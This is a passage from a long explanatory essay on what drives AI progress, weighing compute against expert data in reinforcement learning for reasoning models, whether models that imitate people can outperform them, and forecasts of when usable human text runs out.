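The range of 1 to 100 is wide because few models have both published scores and known compute, and outsiders have to guess which model each reasoning model came from. The gains also vary by task. About 10% of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Performance improved enormously in competition mathematics but hardly at all in guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction.

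Reinforcement learning is decades old, so the new part was making it work on long written reasoning. Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks developers could probably have got interesting results in mathematics from GPT-3 this way. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode (2026), he says the obstacle was many small details, such as bugs and poorly chosen settings. His host, Patel, points out that many researchers were trying to get models to reason in 2022, but success came only after compute had become far more plentiful. Greenblatt agrees that compute helps, because a researcher who can run many large experiments can succeed even with a flawed implementation.

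### The case for compute

Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. They compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the second is the first with some reasoning training added. With its extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved about half the gain on a logarithmic scale, so they credited roughly half to training and half to thinking.

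Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. To correct for this, Ord (2025), in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, drew a line through the newer model's scores at different lengths of thinking and used it to estimate what the model would have scored with as few tokens as the older one used. He attributes the gap between that score and the older model's to training, and the rest of the gain to longer thinking.

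| Test | Gain from training, in percentage points | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On these figures, most of the improvement came from compute that users pay for with every question. The straight line can't be exactly right, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, but Ord also found that training contributed the smaller part when he used S-shaped curves.

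His calculation adds training first and longer thinking second. The order matters because reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of thinking up to 30 times as long. If the older model would have gained nothing from thinking longer, then adding longer thinking first would contribute no points on MATH level 5, and training would contribute all 34. Averaging the two orders gives training 20 points and longer thinking 14. The older model would probably have gained something from more tokens, so this average overstates training's share. Still, longer thinking gets 82% of the gain only when training is counted first, and that figure doesn't mean that longer thinking would have produced most of the gain without the training.

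Developers have since increased the compute for reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), equal to 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

Ord used OpenAI's charts to estimate the effect of such increases. For o1, 100 times as much thinking raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. The chart for o3 fits this pattern, with a 10,000-fold increase in training raising the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord also found that o3, which had roughly ten times as much reinforcement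 learning as o1, needs about a third as many tokens for the same score.

The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because they started from a very small base. In Ord's illustration, if reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase brings that to 10%, and the whole training run costs only about 1.09 times as much as before. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggests that its Grok 4 model had reached this equal split by July 2025.

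Ord also estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, but this figure has much less support than his others. He starts from the roughly 100-fold increase in pretraining compute between GPT generations and treats it as equivalent to 1,000 times as much thinking, relying partly on a study of board games. He then uses the charts for o1 and o3 to convert thinking into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that these data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since those two models. It agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, but adds that training can enable a model to solve tasks that it couldn't have solved with any amount of thinking.

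### Do the gains have a ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues had more control over their experiments, which used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They measured how often a model solved 1,000 problems held back from training, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, B was close to 2 for the paper's final recipe. If B is 2, doubling the compute from C_mid brings the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain, and doubling it again brings the model to 94%.

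Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Better methods sometimes raised the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing improvements one at a time from the finished recipe hardly changed the ceiling and mainly reduced efficiency. As in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the value of one component depended on the others. The study measures compute in GPU-hours, so its efficiency gains include some that came from keeping processors busy rather than from needing fewer operations.

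Two changes that need more compute also raised the ceiling. Raising the limit on the model's reasoning from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger pretrained model had a much higher ceiling than the usual 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

Each ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, so these curves don't show a limit to reinforcement learning in general. Khatri and colleagues also trained repeatedly on the same roughly 52,000 problems and didn't measure what better or more varied problems would have added.

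*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a straight line instead of the S-shaped curve, so each tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning adds the same number of points. The two can be compatible, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight. Cheng and colleagues derive both shapes as approximations of the same process, and find that how reliably they forecast depends on the training problems and the skill being tested. The ceilings reported by Khatri and colleagues remain uncertain.

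The 2026 study also found that a model's pretraining loss predicts its score after a lot of reinforcement learning better than its score before any. Pretraining therefore seems to determine much of what later training can achieve. If so, the effects of the inputs multiply, and some of the gain that appears during reinforcement learning is due to the compute and text used in pretraining.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how developers can shift compute from pre-training to post-training. It used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. In the Epoch AI newsletter *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Edelman, Denain and colleagues (2025) attribute this to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. They expected the reduction to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute.

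This is a problem for the simple scaling claim that each better model needs more total training compute. It is less of a problem if the claim covers all the compute that developers and users apply, because post-training grew and models spent longer thinking. The step from GPT-4o to o1 came largely from the new method, with little contribution from extra training compute. Compute probably explains more of the gains in later models, since by then rival companies knew the basic method and were spending heavily to apply it.

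### The case for data

A model can't learn from a verifier unless someone supplies the tasks, and the gains have been greatest where tasks are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures, which lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, which tests models under conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. This pattern is consistent with new tasks driving the gains, but it doesn't show whether the scarce input was expert knowledge or an understanding of what to build.

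In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that AI companies are building in skills one by one. An industry sells them environments that teach an AI to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel thinks an AI that could learn on the job, as people do, wouldn't need to rehearse every program it might use. He quotes Beren Millidge, who compares this approach with the expert systems of earlier decades, which engineers built by writing specialists' knowledge into programs as rules. Millidge thinks companies now pay specialists for examples of their reasoning and train a model to copy them. On this account, the field is again relying on the hand-supplied knowledge that Sutton warned about in *The Bitter Lesson*, now in the form of training data.

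Patel accepts that it makes sense to build in the ability to use browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose work involved deciding whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher who was present said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each such task.

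Greenblatt disagrees about what made the training better. In his 2026 debate with Patel, he said reinforcement learning environments were much better than in 2024 mainly because companies had learned which ones to build and how to structure them. He said companies had also used huge amounts of AI labour to build them. He thought these changes mattered much more than hiring more experts, and that removing the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't make a huge difference.

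Patel replied with market prices, citing a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data, so by Patel's reasoning compute would be the more important driver. Patel compared data to oil, which is about 1.5% of the economy, though the economy would halt without it. The analogy is fair, but it also means that the price of an input is weak evidence of how much progress it caused.

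Greenblatt and Patel were partly answering different questions. Greenblatt asked what would happen if companies had a quarter as much expert data, while Patel asked how anyone could have improved GPT-3.5's programming from 2022 onwards with no experts at all. Expert data could have been essential at first even if its last two doublings added little.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that training on one difficult programming task costs $10 to $1,000 in compute, for 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Spending a similar amount to build the environment would be reasonable, and $1 billion would pay for a million environments at $1,000 each. He expected better know-how to improve environments more than extra spending would. He called this a form of algorithmic progress because it gets more out of both the money spent on environments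 and the compute used to train on them. The same gain could equally count as better data, which would fit the scaling claim.

At the time, he thought AI systems would struggle to build good environments mostly by themselves. By 2026 he considered them "actually pretty good" at it if they had some idea of what to make. Some of the work suits them because environments for computer use require a lot of routine software engineering, as SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* notes. That engineering takes labour but not a doctor's or a lawyer's judgement.

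Spending on environments is also a poor measure of how much companies use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that some customers use the environments to produce good example solutions, then train models to imitate them. Sellers often don't know which use a customer intends.

Greenblatt proposed an experiment that could help settle the dispute. A leading AI model would build two post-training programmes, both with access to the internet. One would use the best current methods and very few human experts, and the other would use the methods of 2024 and a great many experts. He expects the first to do quite well. Even if it did, some doubt would remain, because the model building the programmes would have learned from years of expert data.

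Patel thinks the disagreement depends on transfer, or how far training on checkable tasks improves a model at everything else. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They trained two open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved the Qwen model's programming but didn't improve the model broadly. These results favour Patel's view, since the reliable gains were in the skills the models had practised.

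The models were small, however, and were trained on one or two subjects, while Greenblatt's argument is about leading models trained on a huge variety of environments. He says it is hard to name a task, even one whose results are difficult to check, on which leading models haven't improved greatly since GPT-4. But companies also improved pretraining over those years and trained models directly on some of those tasks, so the improvement isn't clear evidence of transfer.

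## Can a system that learns from people outperform them?

The claim that progress will level off is persuasive largely because language models start out by imitating people. A perfect imitator would make the same mistakes as people at the same rate, so on average it would score as well as they do. More compute and data would only bring an imperfect imitator closer to that level.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that even a perfect imitator "can only perform as well as the source it is imitating", except that it can outdo people by carrying out the same actions faster and more reliably. They thought imitation was unlikely to compete in the long run with other ways of making AI systems do what their users intend. They added that an imitator might do worse than its source, because someone may solve a problem by noticing an analogy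 with a quite different one, and that insight may leave little trace in what the person does.

This is still the standard view in the field. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, explain that researchers don't generally design an imitator to find better solutions than the expert it learns from. The exceptions they mention add a further mechanism that refines what the imitator has learned.

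Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the argument into a short proof before looking for ways around it. Suppose k people answer the same questions, with average scores of R₁, R₂ and so on. A model that imitates all of them perfectly gives each answer with the average of their probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores:

R_model = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

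A model that perfectly imitates a group of people gets their average score, which can't be higher than the best person's. If three students score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores 60%, 10 points below the best student.

### Arguments about where new knowledge comes from

Other versions of the ceiling argument concern novelty more than scores. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. The psychologists contrast this with perception, causal reasoning and theory-building, whose results people can check against the world and revise when wrong. They argue that nothing in a language model's training serves the same purpose as these processes. They describe imitation as interpolating within what people already know and innovation as extrapolating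 beyond it.

They allow that a model may outdo an individual. They note that a Wikipedia entry contains text that none of its editors could have produced alone, and they think language models generalise in a similar way. They also accept that reinforcement learning systems can discover things, because those systems act on the world and learn from the results. The limit they propose therefore applies to learning from existing text and images.

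In one test, people and models had to solve problems without the usual tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round bottom to trace. In a separate matching task, the participants had to choose the object that goes best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

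| | Matching the usual tool | Finding a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Every model did worse at finding a substitute than at matching, whereas adults did better at finding a substitute. Random guessing would find the substitute a third of the time, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, did much worse than that, presumably because it kept choosing the associated object. But GPT-4 came within 10 points of the children. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the large differences between them suggest that the weaker scores reflected the models of the time more than a fixed limit on learning from text.

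Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, go further and reject the view that AI can generate genuine novelty and new knowledge. They argue that AI makes predictions from data, whereas people reason from theories about cause and effect. A theory can lead someone to believe something the existing data don't support, which Felin and Holweg call a data–belief asymmetry. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. Before the first working aeroplane, a system that only extrapolated from earlier attempts would have predicted that the next one would fail too. A theory of why those attempts failed gives people a reason to try something different and, as Felin and Holweg point out, to run experiments that produce new data.

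Unlike these two groups, Leike and colleagues make a claim about how well an imitator does a task that people already do, which an exam or a chess match can test. If models outscored every person on every exam, that claim would be refuted, but Yiu and colleagues, or Felin and Holweg, could still be right that new knowledge has to come from somewhere other than imitation.

### Averaging out errors

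The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the user takes answers from the model with exactly the probabilities it learned. In practice, people often adjust those probabilities with a setting called temperature, written τ. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them all so that they add up to 1:

new p_i = p_i^(1/τ) / (p_1^(1/τ) + p_2^(1/τ) + …)

A temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 47%, and at 0.1 it rises to 90%. Close to zero, the model almost always gives the most probable answer. If it learned those probabilities from a crowd, that is the crowd's most common answer, so a low temperature works like a vote.

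Voting helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose five advisers answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 60% of the time. A majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

The majority of the five advisers would be right about 68% of the time, although no adviser is right more than 60% of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A model that learned from the five advisers' answers and reproduced them in the same proportions would be right 60% of the time, consistent with the proof. The same model at a low temperature would be right 68% of the time.

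If the advisers all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time and voting doesn't help. Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose all the advisers share a misconception about one fifth of the questions and are independently right 75% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 60% of the time overall. As more advisers join, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% but never passes it, because voting can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

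Zhang and colleagues tested this with real people's decisions, using chess games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained small Transformers with 50 million parameters to predict how each game would continue. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games with caps of 1300 and 1500. The training data presented the games as text, without pictures of the board or the rules of chess, and the training included no reward for good moves.

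The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its levels. A model forfeited if it failed to produce a legal move within five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player they had learned from. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it had learned from at any temperature.

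Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to how weak players lose. They may make reasonable moves for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. Because different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position is usually not a blunder. The data fit this explanation. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by over 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move more often, up from 23% of the time to 30%.

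Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' mistakes are less random. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way, perhaps because stronger players' remaining errors come from things that none of them understand. As support, they found that players under the 1500 cap chose less varied moves in the same position than players under the lower caps. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The third model may instead have failed because a small model without a view of the board can't play much better than 1500, whatever games it learns from. None of the three models got far past that rating, so the experiment can't rule this out.

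In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on the chess study, tested averaging with more control over the errors. They took a large network of facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. Each expert wrote encyclopedia-style paragraphs, and the researchers trained GPT-2 on them. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. But at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

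A group in which most members are wrong can still vote for the right answer if the wrong answers are scattered. If about 20 of 100 experts name the right birthplace and the other 80 name dozens of different places, the right one gets the most votes. But on a yes-or-no question, a group whose members are usually wrong does worse by voting.

### Picking the best expert for each case

The proof also assumes that everyone answers every kind of question equally often. In real text, lawyers write more about law and cryptographers write more about codes. Suppose each is right about 90% of the questions in their own field and 50% in the other's, so that each averages 70% across the two. If the specialist writes 80% of the text in each field, a model that imitates the mixture is right on:

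0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

The model beats both people even at a temperature of 1. If both people wrote equally about both fields, the model would only match their 70%, and if each wrote mostly about the field they didn't know, it would be right on 58% of questions. Abreu and colleagues state that a model can beat two experts in this way only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to write more about it.

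A low temperature can also help select the right answers. Zhang and colleagues prove this for specialists who are always right in their own area and guess at random elsewhere. With ten specialists, equally large areas and five possible answers per question, each specialist is right 28% of the time overall. In their combined data, the right answer to every question has a probability of 28% and each wrong answer has 18%. A model trained on this data gets everything right at a low temperature because it then picks the most probable answer.

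But outsiders rarely guess at random. They often share misconceptions, and then it matters how much they write. In a further experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strongly the experts kept to the areas they knew. The model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew, even if each knew only 1% of the facts. The more the experts strayed from their own areas, the less accurate the model became.

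The web probably meets this condition better in some subjects than in others. Many people without training write about nutrition, for example, but few write about protein chemistry. Developers can shift the balance towards people who know a subject by filtering the training text, provided the filters can identify those people's writing.

### Combining knowledge and handling new cases

In the examples so far, at least one person knew the answer to each question. A model could also combine facts that different people know but haven't shared with each other. Suppose one expert knows which country a singer was born in, and another knows that country's capital. Neither can name the capital of the singer's country of birth, but a model that learned from both might.

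This proved much harder than averaging or picking. Abreu and colleagues used a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and trained it on the separate facts together with 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert knew. It learned the separate facts almost perfectly. On two-step questions that needed two different experts, it answered only 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Wording the separate facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but the experts' knowledge limited how many were available.

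Letting the model write down the intermediate step helped much more. When it named the country before the capital, it answered over 60% of questions correctly. Each step was now something that one of the experts knew, so the model had to pick the right expert twice. Reasoning models routinely write out intermediate steps, which should make it easier for them to combine what different people know. But the experiment covers only chains of two facts in a small model, so it is weak evidence about whether a large model can combine ideas from distant fields.

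Abreu and colleagues group this kind of combination with generalising to new cases, but a model can generalise without combining anybody's knowledge if it learns a rule that holds beyond the examples. Yiu and colleagues mention someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf and infers that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give a more practical case, in which the expert is an algorithm that solves small problems well but is too slow for large ones. An imitator that has learned the pattern in the algorithm's decisions can handle far larger problems than the algorithm can in practice.

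Chess models have to generalise as well. After about the fifteenth move, nearly every game is new, so there are no earlier moves in the same position to count. The models that beat their sources must have treated similar positions alike and taken a kind of vote across them.

A model can sometimes produce better work than any it has seen if asked to. Zhang and colleagues describe the Decision Transformer, an earlier system that learned from records of attempts and their scores. When its developers asked for a higher score than any in the training data, it sometimes achieved one. This requires a pattern that continues past the best example, and records that include scores, which ordinary text usually doesn't.

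### Learning from a single expert

A model that learns from one consistent expert can't take a majority vote among several experts or draw on a second area of knowledge. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, using eight Atari games and NetHack, a dungeon game with a different layout each time. For each Atari game, they first trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded about a billion of its moves. They then trained imitators with 1,000 to 5 million parameters.

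The imitators' scores rose smoothly with training compute, C, and fitted this curve:

score = 1 / (a × C^(−γ) + b)

Here a, b and γ are positive constants fitted to the results. As C grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches its ceiling, 1/b. In the Atari games, that ceiling was the expert's average score, and the best imitators reached it in seven of the eight games. Both the scaling claim and the plateau claim hold in this setting, because all the improvement came from more compute and data, and it stopped at the expert's level.

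That level wasn't tied to human ability. The expert for the game Breakout already played better than people, so its imitators learned to do so too. Tuyls and colleagues conclude that the ceiling would rise or fall with the expert's skill. This is very plausible, but they compared experts across different games rather than training imitators on a good expert and a bad one for the same game.

The game NetHack shows how an imitator can level off below the expert it learns from. The expert was AutoAscend, a rule-based program written by engineers, which averages about 17,000 points, compared with about 127,000 for human players. Tuyls and colleagues trained their best imitator on 55 billion recorded moves, and it scored 7,784. That was far better than earlier imitators but less than half of AutoAscend's average, and the fitted curve flattens out well before reaching AutoAscend's score.

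One possible cause is that AutoAscend uses information its imitators lacked. It tracks events over thousands of steps and checks the player's inventory. When the researchers gave a model more of the game's history, up to about 4,000 steps, its predictions improved, and they improved again when the model could see the inventory. Leike and colleagues' worry about human thinking is similar. If a scientist's paper leaves out the reasoning that led to the idea, a model that learns from the paper lacks information it needs, as the NetHack imitators did.

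### Outperforming each person, or everyone together

A model can outperform every person it learned from without producing anything that people hadn't already recorded. When it picks the best expert for each question, it can do no better than the best answer in its training text. Averaging usually has the same limit, because the winning answer is one that many people have already given. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors, as in their chess results, gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A rating of 1500 is also far below the level of play in the recorded games of chess masters.

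The predicted plateau is at the level of the whole human record, so a model that beats every individual doesn't refute the prediction. But that level would still be very high. No person is up to date in law, medicine, engineering and several thousand other fields, and a model that gave the best recorded answer in all of them would be more widely capable than anyone who has ever lived. AI could therefore improve for a long time, and surpass more and more experts, before it reached that level.

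Combining and generalising challenge the claim more strongly because they can produce answers that nobody has written down. How far they could go depends on the subject. In mathematics, every theorem provable from the usual axioms follows from something people have already recorded, so the axioms hardly limit what a model could find. The difficulty is in searching for the proof, and a model that learned from human mathematics need not stay near what people know if it can search well enough.

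Questions about the physical world are different, because the record may lack the observation needed to answer them. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Yiu and colleagues, describes an experiment with a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. The machine was new, so nobody could have read about it. Some versions needed only a single block, and others needed a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying different blocks, while language models had trouble inferring it from written descriptions of the children's trials.

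The experiment gave those models the children's observations, so it tested their ability to draw conclusions but not to experiment. Later models may well draw the right conclusions from the same descriptions. But some person or system would still have to put the blocks on the machine and see what happens, because text written before the machine existed can't contain those observations.

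## Is the supply of human data running out?

A model that learns from text can reach the level of recorded human knowledge only if its developers have enough text to train it on. If they run out first, progress from imitation could stop well below what people already know. That would look like the plateau in the second claim, but it would come from a shortage of examples rather than a limit on what models can learn from examples.

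### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate, which they revised in 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. Using samples from Common Crawl, they estimated that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

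All of these numbers are uncertain, especially the page count, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Allowing for this, the group got a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The group also estimated that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of writing in 2024. Adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including the parts that search engines can't reach.

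Much of this text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from other researchers' filtering experiments that developers could use 10–40% of web text after removing duplicates. They also treated repeated training on the same text as multiplying the stock by up to five. Together, these adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. For example, keeping a quarter of 510 trillion tokens and using that quarter three times gives about 380 trillion.

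The usable share is hard to estimate. Li and colleagues kept 1.6% of their Common Crawl pool, although that pool still contained duplicates. Stricter filters select better text but leave less of it, so the shortage comes sooner.

### When would developers use it all?

Training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Villalobos and colleagues, who expect the stock of text to grow by at most 10% a year. The largest training sets in 2024 typically had about 10 trillion tokens. If they keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, they will reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full forecast, which also allows for limits on compute, gives a median date of 2028 for training sets to match the stock of text, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if companies train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

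400 trillion tokens would suit a model with 20 trillion parameters, by Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, by the same 6ND formula. That is 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, though newer models may have used more.

The predicted date has moved before. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites the first edition of the forecast as saying that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. By then, results such as RefinedWeb's had led researchers to count filtered web pages as good text, which made the usable stock look much larger. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the revised forecast's date as 2026, which is only the early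 end of the forecast's range.

Few leading companies disclose the size of their training sets, so the forecast is hard to check. DeepSeek is an exception. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training the larger of its two models on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Growth of 2.4 times a year from there would have reached 86 trillion by 2026. The increase from 15 to 33 trillion works out to about 1.5 times a year.

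DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 8% of the effective stock. A developer starting at that level in 2026 would use the whole stock by about 2029 at the faster rate, or 2032 at the slower one. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one company. Epoch AI finds that language datasets in general have grown 3.7-fold a year, and Patel thinks leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek also licenses data from third parties, so some of its 33 trillion tokens may come from outside the public stock.

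If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, doubling the stock of text delays its exhaustion by less than ten months. Any method of making the supply last longer has to save a great deal of text to delay that by much.

### Using the same text again

The cheapest way to stretch the supply of human text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models to measure how quickly repeated text loses its value. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

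They fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15. With that value, four passes over a text are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much. Endless repetition is equivalent to no more than 16 times as much.

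Too much repetition makes a model worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. Some models that went through their text 44 times began to lose accuracy partway through training. They had overfitted, meaning they had learned peculiarities of their training text that made them worse at predicting other text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for ways around this. They asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling, helped. Weight decay pulls each parameter slightly towards zero during training, which discourages overfitting. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. Ensembling means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions.

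With unlimited compute, the combination is projected to do as well as the standard method would with 5.17 times as much text, even though the standard method already repeats its text. The standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best ensemble that the group actually trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

This takes a lot of compute. Baron and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens and found that results from an earlier recipe stopped improving at about 10^19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. When they adjusted the training settings to each model's size and added ensembles, results kept improving up to 10^20 FLOP, where perplexity was 14% below the earlier recipe's best. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model trained on so little text would have about 7 million parameters and use about 4 × 10^15 FLOP, so they used about 24,000 times as much compute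 as the rule prescribes.

These experiments support part of the scaling claim, because extra compute can make up for missing text if the methods are suitable. Without such methods, more compute eventually made the results worse. The datasets were also tiny. Kim and colleagues mainly used 200 million tokens, and DeepSeek's 33 trillion is 165,000 times as many. The experiments went up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Kim and colleagues expect the reduction in data needed to persist beyond that. If it did, a factor of 5.17 would delay the shortage of text by just under two years.

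### Other media, private text and paid experts

Models can also learn from images and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images hold the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and video 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the web's 510 trillion would multiply the raw stock by about four. Even if these tokens were as useful as text, models would use up the added data in less than two years. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to the training data helped as much as doubling the amount of ordinary text, even on tests that involved no programming.

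Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, most of them private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of this text would delay running out of data by about a year and a half. They doubt this will happen, because it would seriously violate people's privacy, the text is probably low in quality, and rival companies each control part of it.

Paying people to write more would increase the amount of data only slightly. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The roughly $1 billion that Scale AI took in would cover their wages for only a day or two.

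AI companies buy expert data for its quality and coverage, which Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes from its quantity. Coverage means which skills the data shows. For example, the web contains many finished financial models but few step-by-step records of someone building one. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce such demonstrations. Scale AI has moved from using crowds of casual workers to hiring qualified specialists, and Mechanize turns complex existing software into training tasks.

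This extends the human record to things that people knew how to do but had never written down. It raises the level that imitation can reach, but it doesn't add to what people know.

### Text written by models

Synthetic data, which is training data that models produce, is plentiful. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model may learn less from another model's text than from the original human text.

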